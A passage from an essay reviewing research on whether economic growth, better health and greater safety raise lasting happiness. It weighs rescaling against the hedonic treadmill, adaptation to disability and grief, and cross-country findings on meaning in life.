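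Even their largest estimate implies a wait of 100 years for a one-point gain in happiness, an effect they also regard as small. But growing one percentage point faster for a century would leave a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. A one-point gain would then mean about 0.7 points for each doubling of income, which is more than the Swedish lottery results imply for a single household. At the 500-year rate, a doubling adds only about 0.14 points. This is an important disagreement about how much income matters, and stating the estimates in years makes it hard to see. Clark and Senik put the question well in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?* (2010), where they ask whether the correlation is "too small to matter".

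The result also depends on which countries are included. When Easterlin and O'Connor require only 10 years of Gallup data instead of 12, the link becomes significant even without the former communist countries. They think the shorter series let short-run movements affect the result. That is plausible, since other researchers also find that the link weakens as the period gets longer. But a result that changes with a two-year difference in the cutoff is weak evidence for either side.

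Growth does not seem to raise happiness more in poor countries than in rich ones, although the evidence on cash and housing might suggest it would. O'Connor (2026), in a later paper also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, reports that the link between growth and happiness was smaller in 71 less developed countries than in developed ones, and significant in neither group. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. Unlike a gift of money to a poor family, national growth can benefit only a few people, or bring pollution and weaken trust between neighbors. O'Connor cites research finding that happiness is more likely to rise with growth where inequality is stable or falling and social ties hold up.

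A flat national average of reported happiness is therefore weak evidence for the adaptation view. People may have got used to their gains, but they may also compare themselves with neighbors who gained as much, or have lost other things over the same period. They may also be happier but rate their happiness by a stricter standard.

### How a stretched scale could hide a gain

Nobody can observe happiness directly, and a scale from 0 to 10 has no fixed unit. Each person decides how good a life has to be to count as a 10. Deaton called the best possible life "a shifting standard that will move upwards with rising living standards". In 1959, someone might have pictured a house with indoor plumbing, while someone today might picture a large house, foreign holidays and good health at 90.

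Rescaling is a change of this kind in what people mean by the numbers. A simple formula shows its effect:

score = 10 × (*h* − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Here *h* is latent happiness, or how happy a person actually is, in a unit that stays the same over time. "Worst" and "best", the two ends of the ruler, are the amounts of happiness that people have in mind for 0 and 10. The table compares three rulers and shows what happens to each person's score after a misfortune that lowers their happiness by 1.5 units.

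| Ruler | Latent happiness | Score | Score after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Stretched, 0 to 15 | 10.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Shifted, 3.5 to 13.5 | 10.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

All three people answer 7, although two of them are 50% happier than the third. On the stretched ruler, each step covers more happiness, so the loss lowers the score by 1 point instead of 1.5. On the shifted ruler, both ends have moved up by the same amount, so the steps are as wide as before and the loss still lowers the score by 1.5 points.

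If the hedonic treadmill explains the flat averages, people are still in the first row. Their lives improved, but their expectations rose too, so they feel no better. In the model of a moving reference level, how people feel depends partly on that level. If rescaling explains the averages, higher expectations change only the number people give. Premise 2, that the gain from better conditions lasts, would then be true even though the surveys seem to refute it.

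The same doubt applies to studies of individuals. Researchers compared people who had won a lottery for the right to immigrate to New Zealand with people who had lost it. The winners earned far more afterward but did not report higher well-being, and the researchers suspected that the winners had begun to judge their lives by a stricter standard. A similar shift could explain some of the fading satisfaction among the families with new houses in Latin America.

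### Comparing memories with old answers

For decades, Americans have told pollsters that their lives are better than they were five years earlier, yet their average rating of their current lives has hardly risen. These results conflict if people remember accurately and use the scale the same way throughout. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use this mismatch to estimate how people's use of the scale has changed. They combined surveys from 1959 to 2008 in which Americans placed themselves on the ladder and also said where they had stood five years before.

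In 1959 Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964 they rated their current lives 6.81, but remembered their position five years earlier as 5.92. The 1964 answers therefore imply an improvement of 0.89 steps, whereas the two current ratings differ by only 0.23. Prati and Senik interpret most of the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 as rescaling. They attribute a small part of it to memory error, because when they questioned 1,647 Americans twice in January 2024, two weeks apart, people remembered their first answer as 0.12 lower on average than it was.

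After this correction, an answer of 6.58 on the 1959 ruler matches 6.04 on the 1964 ruler. One match is not enough to tell how each end of the ruler moved, so Prati and Senik work out two cases. If only the top moved, the ruler stretched by a factor of 6.58 ÷ 6.04, or 1.09, and the 1964 score becomes 6.81 × 1.09 = 7.42 on the 1959 ruler. If both ends moved up by the same amount, they moved by 0.54, and the corrected score is 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35.

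Repeating this step nine times, with five-year averages, extends the series to 2008. If the ruler stretched, the average American was about two and a half times as happy in 2008 as in 1959, with a corrected score of 17.2 on the old ruler. If the ruler shifted, happiness roughly doubled. GDP per person almost tripled over the same period. The uncorrected score also rose, from 6.58 to 7.28, but the increases came when the data switched from one survey to another.

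The corrected series depends heavily on memory. Prati and Senik assume that the average error is the same whether people look back two weeks or five years. They cite a test in which 557 British people recalled their income and were on average no further off after two years than after one. But people can look up or work out their past income, which they can't do with a feeling from five years ago. People who believe in progress may also remember the past as worse than it was, and more so the further back they look.

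In the version of Prati and Senik's estimate where the scale shifts, it moves by 5.57 points over nine steps, or 0.62 a step. The correction would vanish if people underestimated their past happiness by about 0.74 points over five years, instead of by 0.12, the error over two weeks. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found that happiness rose, though by much less. In South Africa, however, the error over just two weeks was 0.44, so an error of 0.74 over five years is possible.

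Easterlin explained these memories differently. He thought that when people are asked about the past, they recall their circumstances, such as a small apartment and an old car, and judge them by what they expect now. So they would rate the past too low even if they had been just as happy then as they are now. His explanation is consistent with the hedonic treadmill.

Bad years offer some help in separating real change from faulty memory, because people who always remembered the past as worse than it was would report an improvement even in a bad year. In slides on the same project, Prati and Senik report that Germans rated their lives 7.66 on average in 2020, slightly higher than the 7.60 of 2019, despite the pandemic. Looking back in 2022, members of the same panel put 2020 at 6.67 and 2019 at 7.21. The year's reputation may have influenced their memories by then, but a French survey that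 asked about the previous year during the pandemic also points to a fall in 2020. In Ukraine, the average score was the same in 2023 as in 2018, before the Russian invasion, but the corrected score was almost two steps lower. Ukrainians may have fully adapted to the war, which would explain the uncorrected figures, but it seems likelier that they had lowered their idea of the best life they could hope for.

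Prati and Senik also checked the method by asking 990 people in Britain directly whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. The answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the change in score over the year, but 0.53 to 0.60 with the corrected change. This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because people answered the direct question and the question about the past in the same interview. A bad mood or a belief that life is improving would affect both answers.

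Prati and Senik stress that both explanations fit the same data, and they do not claim to have refuted the treadmill. They note that the corrected series assumes no adaptation at all, just as the uncorrected one assumes no rescaling. They call both assumptions implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie in between. Their work gives good reason to doubt that Americans became no happier, but it does not show that they became twice as happy.

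### Whether life events have smaller effects than before

The table of rulers suggests a test that does not rely on memory. If the ruler has stretched, losing a job or finding a partner should change people's scores less than it used to. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looked for this change in about 650,000 observations from the German panel from 1991 to 2022.

He began with 13 events and kept the five that clearly affected satisfaction in the same direction in every period: unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. For each event, he compared the change in people's satisfaction over the year with the change among people who could have experienced it but did not. He set the effect in 1991–95 to 1 and tracked how it changed, adjusting for age and for how common the event was in each region.

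The average effect fell by about 35 percent. If the bottom of the ruler stayed fixed, the top would have moved from 10 to about 15.4. Germans answered about 7.4 in the late 2010s, which would be about 11 on the early-1990s ruler. The table's stretched ruler is close to this estimate.

But the effects of the five events changed by different amounts. The effect of unemployment roughly halved, from −0.6 to −0.3 points, and the effects of moving in together and starting a new relationship also shrank. The effect of separation showed no change, and the effect of a partner's death was about 17 percent larger by the end. A stretched scale should shrink all five effects by the same proportion. Harrison replies that the estimates for bereavement are very imprecise, ranging from a 37 percent fall to a 72 percent rise. That is fair, but it also means that the average depends mostly on the events whose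 effects did shrink, which are the ones he could measure precisely.

These events may actually matter less than they used to. Moving in with someone is a smaller step than it was when most couples expected to marry soon afterward. Harrison finds several explanations of this sort less convincing than rescaling, because they seem devised to fit the result and are often hard to test, but he says he cannot rule them out. When he left out people who had already been through an event, the decline shrank to about 20 percent.

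One of his checks counts against the usual account of rescaling. If people raise their standards for happiness because they have become richer and expect more, the decline should disappear once the analysis takes income into account, but it did not. He suggests that social media or changing attitudes between generations may have raised standards instead.

The test also cannot detect a shift in the scale, as the last row of the table shows. If the bottom of the scale had fallen by about 4 points while the scale stretched, a score of 7.4 would mean the same as it did in 1991, and Germans would be no happier. That would be a large fall, but many people do seem to revise the bottom of their scale. In the American survey by Prati and Senik, 42 percent said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years before, and 32 percent said their idea of the worst possible life was lower.

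### Whether unhappy people still leave

Harrison had earlier tried a different test on German data and reached the opposite conclusion. That test built on *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022), which found in about 700,000 observations that people's ratings of their feelings predict their later actions in much the same way across different areas of life. For example, someone who rates a job 3 out of 10 is more likely to quit than someone who rates it 8.

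Harrison reasoned that if people have become happier but also stricter in scoring their happiness, a 3 today stands for a better job than a 3 did in 1990. A low score should then be less likely to lead someone to leave. But from 1990 to 2022, reported unhappiness continued to predict leaving jobs and partners as well as it had, or slightly better, which suggests that people were still using the scale in the same way.

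Readers of his post on this raised several objections, and he later took it down because he thought the method half-baked. One objection was that quitting and divorce have become easier and carry less stigma, so the same unhappiness may now lead more people to leave. Another was that people leave when they see something better elsewhere. If other jobs and relationships have also improved, people who answer 3 may be as likely to leave as before, even though a 3 now stands for more happiness than it used to.

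The most serious objection is that a stretched ruler need not weaken the link. Suppose each unit of latent happiness lowers the chance of quitting by one percentage point. On a ruler from 0 to 10, each step up lowers it by one point. On a ruler from 0 to 15, each step covers 1.5 units and lowers it by 1.5 points, which strengthens the link. The opposite happens if happiness mainly matters to people who are close to leaving, and hardly at all to those who are content. Unless we know which is true, we cannot say what result stretching should produce. His slightly stronger link could even be a sign of stretching. The result is some evidence against an upward shift of the whole ruler, but it does not cancel the evidence from life events.

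### What would separate the explanations

To tell whether people have changed how they use the rating scale, researchers need them to rate something whose true value stays the same. One option is a vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whose satisfaction people rate on the same scale as their own. If people in 1990 gave the character a 7 and people today give the same character a 5, the standard has become stricter. Harrison's review of this work reports only modest changes in how people use the scale. However, few long-running surveys include vignettes, and people may interpret a character's feelings differently depending on their own lives.

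Vignettes distinguish the two explanations better when they describe feelings rather than living conditions. A story about a family with one small car and no foreign holidays would get a lower rating today under either explanation, because people who have adapted to more might really be unhappy with so little. A vignette could instead describe a woman who laughs with friends most days, sleeps well and seldom worries. Her rating would fall if people had become stricter in how they use the scale, but the treadmill gives no reason for it to fall.

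Some researchers also ask people to rate things unrelated to happiness, such as the brightness of a light or the color of a shape. The answers show who tends to give high ratings, which helps when comparing people. They are less useful for comparisons over time, because someone's idea of a bright light can stay the same while their idea of a good life changes.

In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (2020), the philosopher Michael Plant explains why different people might interpret a happiness scale in the same way. People want others to understand their answers, so they look for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose. He thinks they take the ends of the scale to be the lowest and highest levels of happiness that occur in practice, with equal steps in between. If he is right, the scores of two people in the same year are comparable. But if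 the happiest lives keep getting happier, the top score will come to represent more happiness, and scores from 1960 and 2020 will not be comparable.

Asking people directly how their happiness has changed avoids part of the problem, because they need only one standard to judge both times. In *Why you should measure subjective changes* (2025), Kaiser and Prati find that answers to such questions respond more to life events, and follow objective benefits more closely, than the difference between two scores given at different times. The answers still depend on memory, and people may recall their past circumstances rather than their past feelings.

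Questions about yesterday may be the most useful check, because people can say whether they laughed or worried a lot without imagining a best possible life. If rescaling hides a large gain, reported enjoyment should rise as countries grow richer even where satisfaction is flat, whereas if people are on a treadmill, both should be flat. The economists Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger found that life circumstances had similar effects on feelings and on satisfaction, and saw little evidence of rescaling in this. The *World Happiness Report* data also show no detectable link between national income and positive feelings the previous day, with freedom and social support held constant. So far, the evidence on feelings favors the treadmill, while the evidence from memories and life events favors rescaling. A mixture of the two would explain most of this evidence, with some real gain in how people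 judge their lives and a much smaller one in how their days feel.

Gallup's World Poll used to ask people to rate their lives five years earlier. Gallup dropped the question in 2009 and brought it back in 2023. If it still asks the question in 2028, researchers will be able to compare how people in many countries remember their lives in 2023 with how their compatriots rated theirs at the time. Prati and Senik recommend that surveys also ask people how satisfied they were two weeks earlier, to estimate the error in memory separately for each country.

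## Whether less disease, danger and early death raises lasting welfare

People seem to get used to gains, such as a bigger house or bank balance, more easily than to losses. Less disease, danger and early death mostly means fewer losses. If people's welfare recovered completely after illness and grief, preventing them would add years of life but do little to make each day better. Premise 2, that the gain from better conditions lasts, would then fail for health as well as for money. Researchers have studied this recovery most closely in people who become ill or disabled.

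### How far people recover from disability

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used a British survey that interviews the same people every year. They counted people as disabled if long-term illness or impairment stopped them from working. Among the 61 people who became disabled and had answered for at least five years in a row, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 was about 4.8 in each of the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year they first reported it and 4.1 two years later. They had regained a little over a third of what they lost. Among the very few whose disability came from an accident, satisfaction fell by almost 2 points and recovered slightly more than half of that within two years.

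Oswald and Powdthavee then used the whole survey to compare newly disabled people with people who had also been disabled for the previous three years. Moderately disabled people, who could still dress, climb stairs and do housework, were 0.41 points less satisfied at first and 0.20 points less satisfied after three years, a recovery of about half. For severely disabled people, the loss shrank from 0.60 to 0.41 points, a recovery of about a third.

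Using the same British survey and the German panel, the psychologist Richard Lucas found that disability lowered happiness by between 0.40 and 1.27 SD, with little recovery over the following years. Oswald and Powdthavee, who found partial recovery, attribute the difference to method. Their preferred equations compare each person only with the same person in other years. When they also compared different people, which is closer to Lucas's method, the recovery vanished. People who become disabled tend to be less satisfied even beforehand, so comparing them with others can make an old difference look like lasting harm. That favors the estimates of partial recovery, although these are unstable, and recovery from severe disability rose to more than 60 percent among people who answered the survey every year.

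Ta (2019), in *Adaptation To Disability*, used a newer British survey and a broader definition of disability that includes people who work. Three or more years after the disability began, people had regained between 20 and 80 percent of their lost satisfaction. Ta included only people whose satisfaction had fallen when they became disabled. Some of them had probably answered on a bad day and would have scored higher the next year anyway, so the method is likely to overstate recovery. Disabilities that limited people through emotional problems did more harm than physical ones.

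Common diseases lower life satisfaction less than severe disability does, but satisfaction recovers slowly. Stacherl and Sauzet (2023), in *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development*, followed 3,847 Germans who developed cancer, heart disease, diabetes or a stroke, at an average age of 62. Their life satisfaction dropped by 0.18 points on a 0 to 10 scale, then rose by about 0.03 points a year. At that rate, it would take about six years to recover fully. Their satisfaction with their health fell by 0.38 points and did not recover. These figures leave out people who died or dropped out before answering twice after the diagnosis, who were probably among the sickest.

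The 0.18-point drop in life satisfaction after a stroke is about as large as the gain from a $260,000 prize, at the rate found in the Swedish lotteries. People would surely pay much more than that to avoid a stroke, so either they overestimate the harm or life satisfaction doesn't reflect all of it.

### Moods on dialysis

People might rate their lives generously and still have miserable days. To check for this, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, recorded moods as they happened. They studied 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that cleaned their blood, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For seven days, both groups carried handheld computers that beeped at random moments, usually once every 90 minutes, and rated their mood at each beep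 from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

The dialysis patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was so small that the true gap could also be as large as about 0.3. The healthy people estimated that they averaged 0.67 in a typical week and would average −0.38 on dialysis, a drop of about one point.

Nobody had recorded the patients' moods before their kidneys failed, and only 35 percent of the patients the researchers approached agreed to take part. Those who declined reported a typical mood of 0.74 on average, so refusals probably did not distort the result. The study also could not include patients who had already died.

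The patients also overestimated how much their illness lowered their mood. They thought their mood would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what healthy people actually felt. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients were imagining the joy of being cured, which would fade, rather than ordinary life in good health.

### When hope slows adaptation

Whether people expect to get better may affect how well they adapt. A colostomy redirects the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where waste collects in a bag. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients for six months after this operation or a similar one. The change was permanent for 30 of them, while the other 41 could hope to have it reversed. Whether surgeons can reverse it depends mostly on anatomy, so both groups were living with much the same disability.

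A week after leaving the hospital, the patients with a permanent change averaged 5.57 on the 0 to 10 ladder, and after six months they averaged 6.89. The patients hoping for a reversal fell from 5.80 to 5.29. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off adjusting while they think they may not need to, and that the prospect of a better future makes the present look worse.

By the end of the study, only 33 patients were still giving usable answers, and 14 of them were waiting for a reversal. Smith and colleagues had excluded the scores of patients who had already had one, so those still waiting may have been unhappy because their own reversal was late. The researchers adjusted for symptoms and for the illness behind the operation, but not for disappointment at the delay. The result is suggestive at best. If it is right, patients in a society where medicine keeps improving might find it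 harder to adapt to conditions that doctors cannot yet cure.

### Whether patients grade their lives more leniently

Ill people might also report good lives because they have lowered their standards. Health researchers use the term response shift for a change in what a person's answers mean. In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) distinguish recalibration, a change in the standard a person uses to choose a rating, from changes in which parts of life the person values and how they define quality of life. Recalibration is the same as the rescaling that may have hidden gains in national happiness.

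The term "response shift" dates from 1979. People who took part in a program meant to make them less dogmatic rated themselves as more dogmatic afterward, yet said in interviews that it had helped. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the researchers suspected that the participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic. They proposed asking people at the end to rate again how they had been at the start. Suppose a woman rates her tiredness at 5 out of 10 before chemotherapy and 6 afterward, but then says she had really been at 3 before. By her new standard, her tiredness has risen by 3 points, not 1. This "then-test" relies on memory, which may be wrong.

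People who value different things after an illness may really be better off for it. A runner who loses the use of her legs, for example, can adapt by putting more into her friendships. But patients might also report a better quality of life only because they have started rating more leniently. To tell these apart, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life that goes with 25 conditions, from needing glasses to drive to being paralyzed from the neck down. Patients who were only more lenient should have given every condition a higher score and left the order unchanged. Instead, patients placed their own disease higher in the order than healthy people did, and used the scale for other conditions in much the same way.

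This rules out general leniency, but patients could still be lenient about their own disease alone. They also don't seem to be pretending to be happier than they are. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a telephone survey in which people with Parkinson's disease rated their lives. Half thought the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half thought it came from university researchers surveying the area. Both groups were equally satisfied.

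Other evidence suggests that some leniency is common. A review by Sawatzky and colleagues found that 130 of 150 studies detected at least one response shift, though only 16 percent of the 4,868 tests did. The typical recalibration was between 0.20 and 0.30 SD. The recovery from 3.7 to 4.1 among newly disabled Britons is about 0.3 SD, so a recalibration of ordinary size could account for most of it. Oswald and Powdthavee found a similar recovery in a separate score for psychiatric distress, so lenient grading probably doesn't explain the whole recovery. If it explains part of it, disability does more lasting harm than the surveys suggest.

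### Why contented patients still want a cure

Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people with colostomies imagined they had 120 months to live and said how many they would give up to spend the rest with a normal bowel. The median answer was 18 months. In an older study, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys. Yet both groups report moods close to those of healthy people.

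Patients' mistaken forecasts explain some of their willingness to give up years of life for a cure. Suppose a year is worth its average mood, with 0 as the neutral point. Ten years on dialysis at an average mood of 0.70 then come to 7 points. A healthy person, at an average of 0.83, collects 7 points in about 8.4 years, so a patient who cared only about mood should give up at most about 1.6 years for a cure. Patients who believe that health would bring them a mood of 1.16 expect to collect 7 points in about six years, and so would give up about four. Their forecasts would therefore explain large sacrifices, but not giving up more than half of their remaining years. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different patients, decades apart.

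Correcting people's forecasts of life with a disability does not seem to change what they would sacrifice to avoid it. Loewenstein and Ubel report an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events and how their feelings about them had changed. Afterward, the participants rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly, but they were willing to give up just as many years of life, or accept just as high a risk of death, to avoid these conditions.

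Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that mood does not capture, such as what they are able to do and whether their lives make a good story. In another study, people could shorten a healthy life in exchange for a better final month, with less pain and more control over their care. The median person gave up more than eight months to improve every aspect of that month, a trade that people who only added up their moods would never make.

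A hedonist has to say that the patients who would pay so much are mistaken, but someone who thinks health and the freedom to act are good in themselves can say they are right. Sen would similarly say that Rogini needs her cure even if she is already cheerful. On that view, most of the gain from curing a disease lasts as long as the patient stays well, whatever happens to their mood.

### How many parents lose a child

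Death harms the people left behind as well as the person who dies. If each child faces the same risk of dying, *p*, independently of the others, the share of mothers with *n* children who lose at least one is:

share = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Births per mother | Children who die | Mothers who lose at least one | Average deaths per mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 40% | 64% | 0.8 |
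| 6 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.008 |

The top row resembles much of the past, and the bottom row resembles a rich country today. Nearly every mother in the top row loses a child, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the bottom row. Smaller families account for only a little of the change. Mothers of six in a low-mortality country are far less likely to lose a child than mothers of two where 40 percent of children die.

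Real risks are not independent, because poverty and bad water affect the same families repeatedly. If half of families faced a risk of 20 percent and half a risk of 60 percent, 87 percent of mothers with six children would lose at least one, rather than 95 percent. The number of deaths would be the same, but they would fall more heavily on some mothers.

The lasting welfare gain from fewer early deaths depends on how long grief lasts. Findings on widows and widowers conflict. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* counts the death of a spouse among the events associated with lasting changes in well-being. But Ta's survey of research on marriage, divorce and widowhood lists studies that found full, partial or no adaptation, depending on data and method.

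Parents who have lost a child are harder to study in rich countries because there are so few of them. If 0.8 percent of mothers have lost a child, a survey of 10,000 would include about 80, whose losses happened at widely varying times. Lacey and colleagues asked people to rate life after a child's painless death in a car accident. The average rating was 24 out of 100, below paraplegia (32) and a colostomy (38), and only paralysis from the neck down scored lower. But most of these people were presumably imagining the loss, and healthy people were very inaccurate when they imagined life on dialysis.

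If losing a child permanently lowered a mother's life satisfaction by half a point, moving from the top row of the table to the bottom would raise the average for all mothers by 0.47 points. That is more than twice the rise on the ladder associated with a doubling of national income. If grief faded completely, there would be no lasting gain on this measure. The half point is only an assumption, and with a good estimate of it we would know a great deal more about how much modern medicine has done for the living.

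Averages could also hide recurring grief. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that people may return to their usual mood after a death and still have sudden spells of grief for years. If grief overwhelmed a mother for ten minutes a week, and she answered 43 random beeps a week, as the healthy people in the dialysis study did on average, a beep would come during those minutes about once every four months, and her average mood would look normal.

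### Whether people get used to danger

Greyling and Rossouw (2024), in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, describe a study by Welsch of average happiness in 44 countries with civil conflicts. People were less happy when the number of victims per 1,000 inhabitants was rising, whereas the number itself mattered less. Welsch concluded that people partly adapt to war. He thought that a death in the family may be easier to bear when many neighbors have also lost relatives, though grief might also build up with each death. The same reasoning could apply to parents in times when nearly everyone lost a child.

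If people do get used to a steady level of killing, peace would bring less lasting happiness than one would expect, because they would get used to that too. But surveys in a civil war may make adaptation look more complete than it is, because interviewers probably reach safer areas more easily and cannot interview people who have been killed. The same can happen if people change how they use the rating scale, as they seem to have done in wartime Ukraine.

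Greyling and Rossouw used software to score the mood of tweets in ten countries that were not fighting in the war in Ukraine. Happiness fell after Russia invaded and returned to its earlier level in about three weeks. It had fallen more when governments imposed COVID-19 lockdowns, and recovered in about two weeks. This shows how quickly people stop reacting to alarming news, but not how they would react to shelling in their own street. A tweet's mood also depends on its subject, and most people soon go back to writing about other things.

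American families who left very poor neighborhoods made lasting gains, which is a more hopeful sign if part of those gains came from feeling safer.

### Why safety leaves no felt gain

In *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, Sprangers and Schwartz (2008) explain why disabled people are happier than others expect with the idea that conditions matter only while they attract attention. The same idea applies to safety. A mother whose children are all vaccinated against measles has no reason to think about the disease, though her grandmother may have thought about it every winter.

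The moving reference level model gives the same result. If illness pushes a woman's conditions down from 20 to 10 and she adapts slowly, she loses 40 points of welfare in total. A vaccine that prevents the illness is therefore worth 40 points to her, but she never feels better for having had it. The benefit is visible only by comparison with what would have happened without the vaccine, and she cannot make that comparison because she does not know she would have fallen ill.

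National averages of life satisfaction reflect part of the benefit, since fewer people are ill or grieving when surveyed, but they spread it over the whole population. If the share of people with a severe disability falls from 10 to 5 percent, and each case would have lowered that person's satisfaction by a lasting 0.4 points, the national average rises by only 0.02 points, too little for most surveys to detect.

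Saving lives can even lower average well-being. If 100 people rate their lives at 6 and doctors save ten more who are in poor health and rate theirs at 4, the average falls from 6 to about 5.8, although nobody is worse off and ten people are alive who would have died. The weak link between healthy life expectancy and national well-being scores is therefore unsurprising, and it is poor evidence that health matters little.

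### What would settle the size of the gain

As with money, a good test would survey people before the event and compare them with others. Oswald and Powdthavee add that the event should be at least partly outside people's control. Studies of illness have come close to this standard, but research on bereaved parents and on safety is much further from it.

Researchers could study both through a health program that cannot reach every village at once, such as one for clean water or malaria nets. If its organizers chose the order of the villages at random, researchers could compare mothers in the early villages with mothers in the late ones. They would ask each mother how likely she thought it was that one of her children would die, how satisfied she was with her life and, for a week each year, how she felt at random moments. Having mothers rank conditions, as in Lacey's study, would help show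 whether they had begun to grade more leniently. Sprangers and Schwartz also recommend collecting reports of momentary feelings and following people for many years.

The study would have to be large. Suppose the program cut the share of mothers who lost a child from 10 to 5 percent, and each loss lowered life satisfaction by a lasting 1 SD. The average effect would be 0.05 SD, and researchers would need about 6,300 mothers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Following bereaved mothers directly takes far fewer people, because the average effect among them is much larger. But researchers would need to have interviewed them before the death, so they would still have to start with a large group of mothers.

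The effect on mothers who lost no child would show whether safety itself improves life. If those in the early villages worried less after one year but not after ten, the relief would have faded, as the adaptation view predicts. Even then, the program would have saved children's lives and spared their mothers grief.

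## Whether people in richer countries find less meaning

Studies of money, housing and illness mostly measure how satisfied people are and how they feel. They do not test the fear behind Mill's crisis and Nietzsche's last man, that people who lack nothing will have no purpose. If comfort weakens people's sense of purpose, people in the countries where comfort is most common should be less likely to report having one.

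Oishi and Diener's *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014) compared 132 countries using the Gallup World Poll. Life satisfaction was much higher in rich countries, but the sense that life has meaning, measured with a single question from Gallup's 2007 survey, was more common in poor ones. The blogger Connor Wood traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that modern, wealthy societies offer people less meaning.

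*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of research, reports a correlation of −0.33 between a country's average satisfaction and its average sense of meaning, so one accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in the other. People in more satisfied countries tend to report less meaning, but there are many exceptions.

### The Global Flourishing Study

Two questions in the Global Flourishing Study concern meaning. Participants rate how worthwhile they find the things they do and how far they agree, from 0 to 10, with the statement "I understand my purpose in life". *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, a methods paper for the study, lists the average answers to the question about purpose. The table shows some of these averages alongside scores on VanderWeele and colleagues' flourishing index, excluding its two financial questions.

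| Country | Purpose | Flourishing without finances |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.87 | 8.47 |
| Mexico | 8.44 | 8.19 |
| Philippines | 8.45 | 8.11 |
| Israel | 8.44 | 8.00 |
| Tanzania | 8.02 | 7.48 |
| United States | 6.99 | 7.18 |
| Sweden | 6.65 | 7.04 |
| United Kingdom | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Turkey | 7.20 | 6.59 |
| Japan | 5.67 | 5.93 |

Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines have the highest flourishing scores of the 22 countries, and Japan, Turkey and the United Kingdom have the lowest. The average score for purpose is 7.0 in the nine richest places in the study and 8.1 in the other 13. That gap is nearly half a standard deviation, far larger than any effect of money in the Swedish lotteries. Leaving out Japan only narrows it from 1.1 points to 0.95.

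The relation is far from consistent, however. Indonesia is several times richer than Tanzania, yet Indonesians report more purpose. Israel is richer than Japan and about as rich as Britain, yet Israelis report as much purpose as Mexicans do.

In an interview, *The things that money can't buy* (Laine Perfas, 2026), VanderWeele said that in every wave of interviews so far, richer countries have tended to score higher on life evaluation and financial security, and lower on meaning, relationships and concern for others. In the newest results, hope, gratitude, good relationships and the freedom to pursue what matters had positive effects everywhere, and these were largest in the more developed countries. If those effects are causal, people in rich countries have the most to gain from these things.

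VanderWeele and colleagues call the negative relation between GDP per person and meaning particularly striking, but they say they are not claiming that GDP lowers meaning. They ask how countries could have both wealth and meaning.

The pattern is different in *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which uses surveys of 1.2 million people in 162 countries between 2009 and 2019 and scores purpose from 0 to 1. Canada and New Zealand score 0.81, while Indonesia and the United States score 0.79. Australia ranks third in the world on overall flourishing but 19th of 22 on the index in the table. Gallup collected the data for both studies but asked different questions, so the size of the gap between rich and poorer countries, and perhaps whether there is one, depends on how interviewers ask about purpose.

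### How a relation can reverse within countries

VanderWeele told Laine Perfas that within a country, people with more financial security tend to report more meaning, and that he found the reversal between countries "a bit shocking". Oishi similarly observed that Americans who are satisfied with their lives tend to find them meaningful, but that comparing whole societies shows a completely different pattern, according to Psychologie Aktuell's *residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life*.

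Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. In it, each country has a poorer half and a richer half, and meaning is scored from 0 to 10.

| | Poorer half: income | Poorer half: meaning | Richer half: income | Richer half: meaning | Average meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $2,000 | 8.0 | $4,000 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Country B | $16,000 | 6.6 | $32,000 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

In both countries, people with twice the income report 0.4 points more meaning. Yet the average in B, where everyone is eight times richer, is 1.4 points lower. Concluding from the two averages alone that money makes people's lives feel emptier would be an ecological fallacy, because richer people within each country report more meaning.

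Suppose country A becomes eight times richer. If income itself raises meaning and nothing else changes, the average will rise by 0.4 for each of three doublings, from 8.2 to 9.4. If growth also makes A resemble B in other ways, the average could fall to 6.8. The table is consistent with both forecasts.

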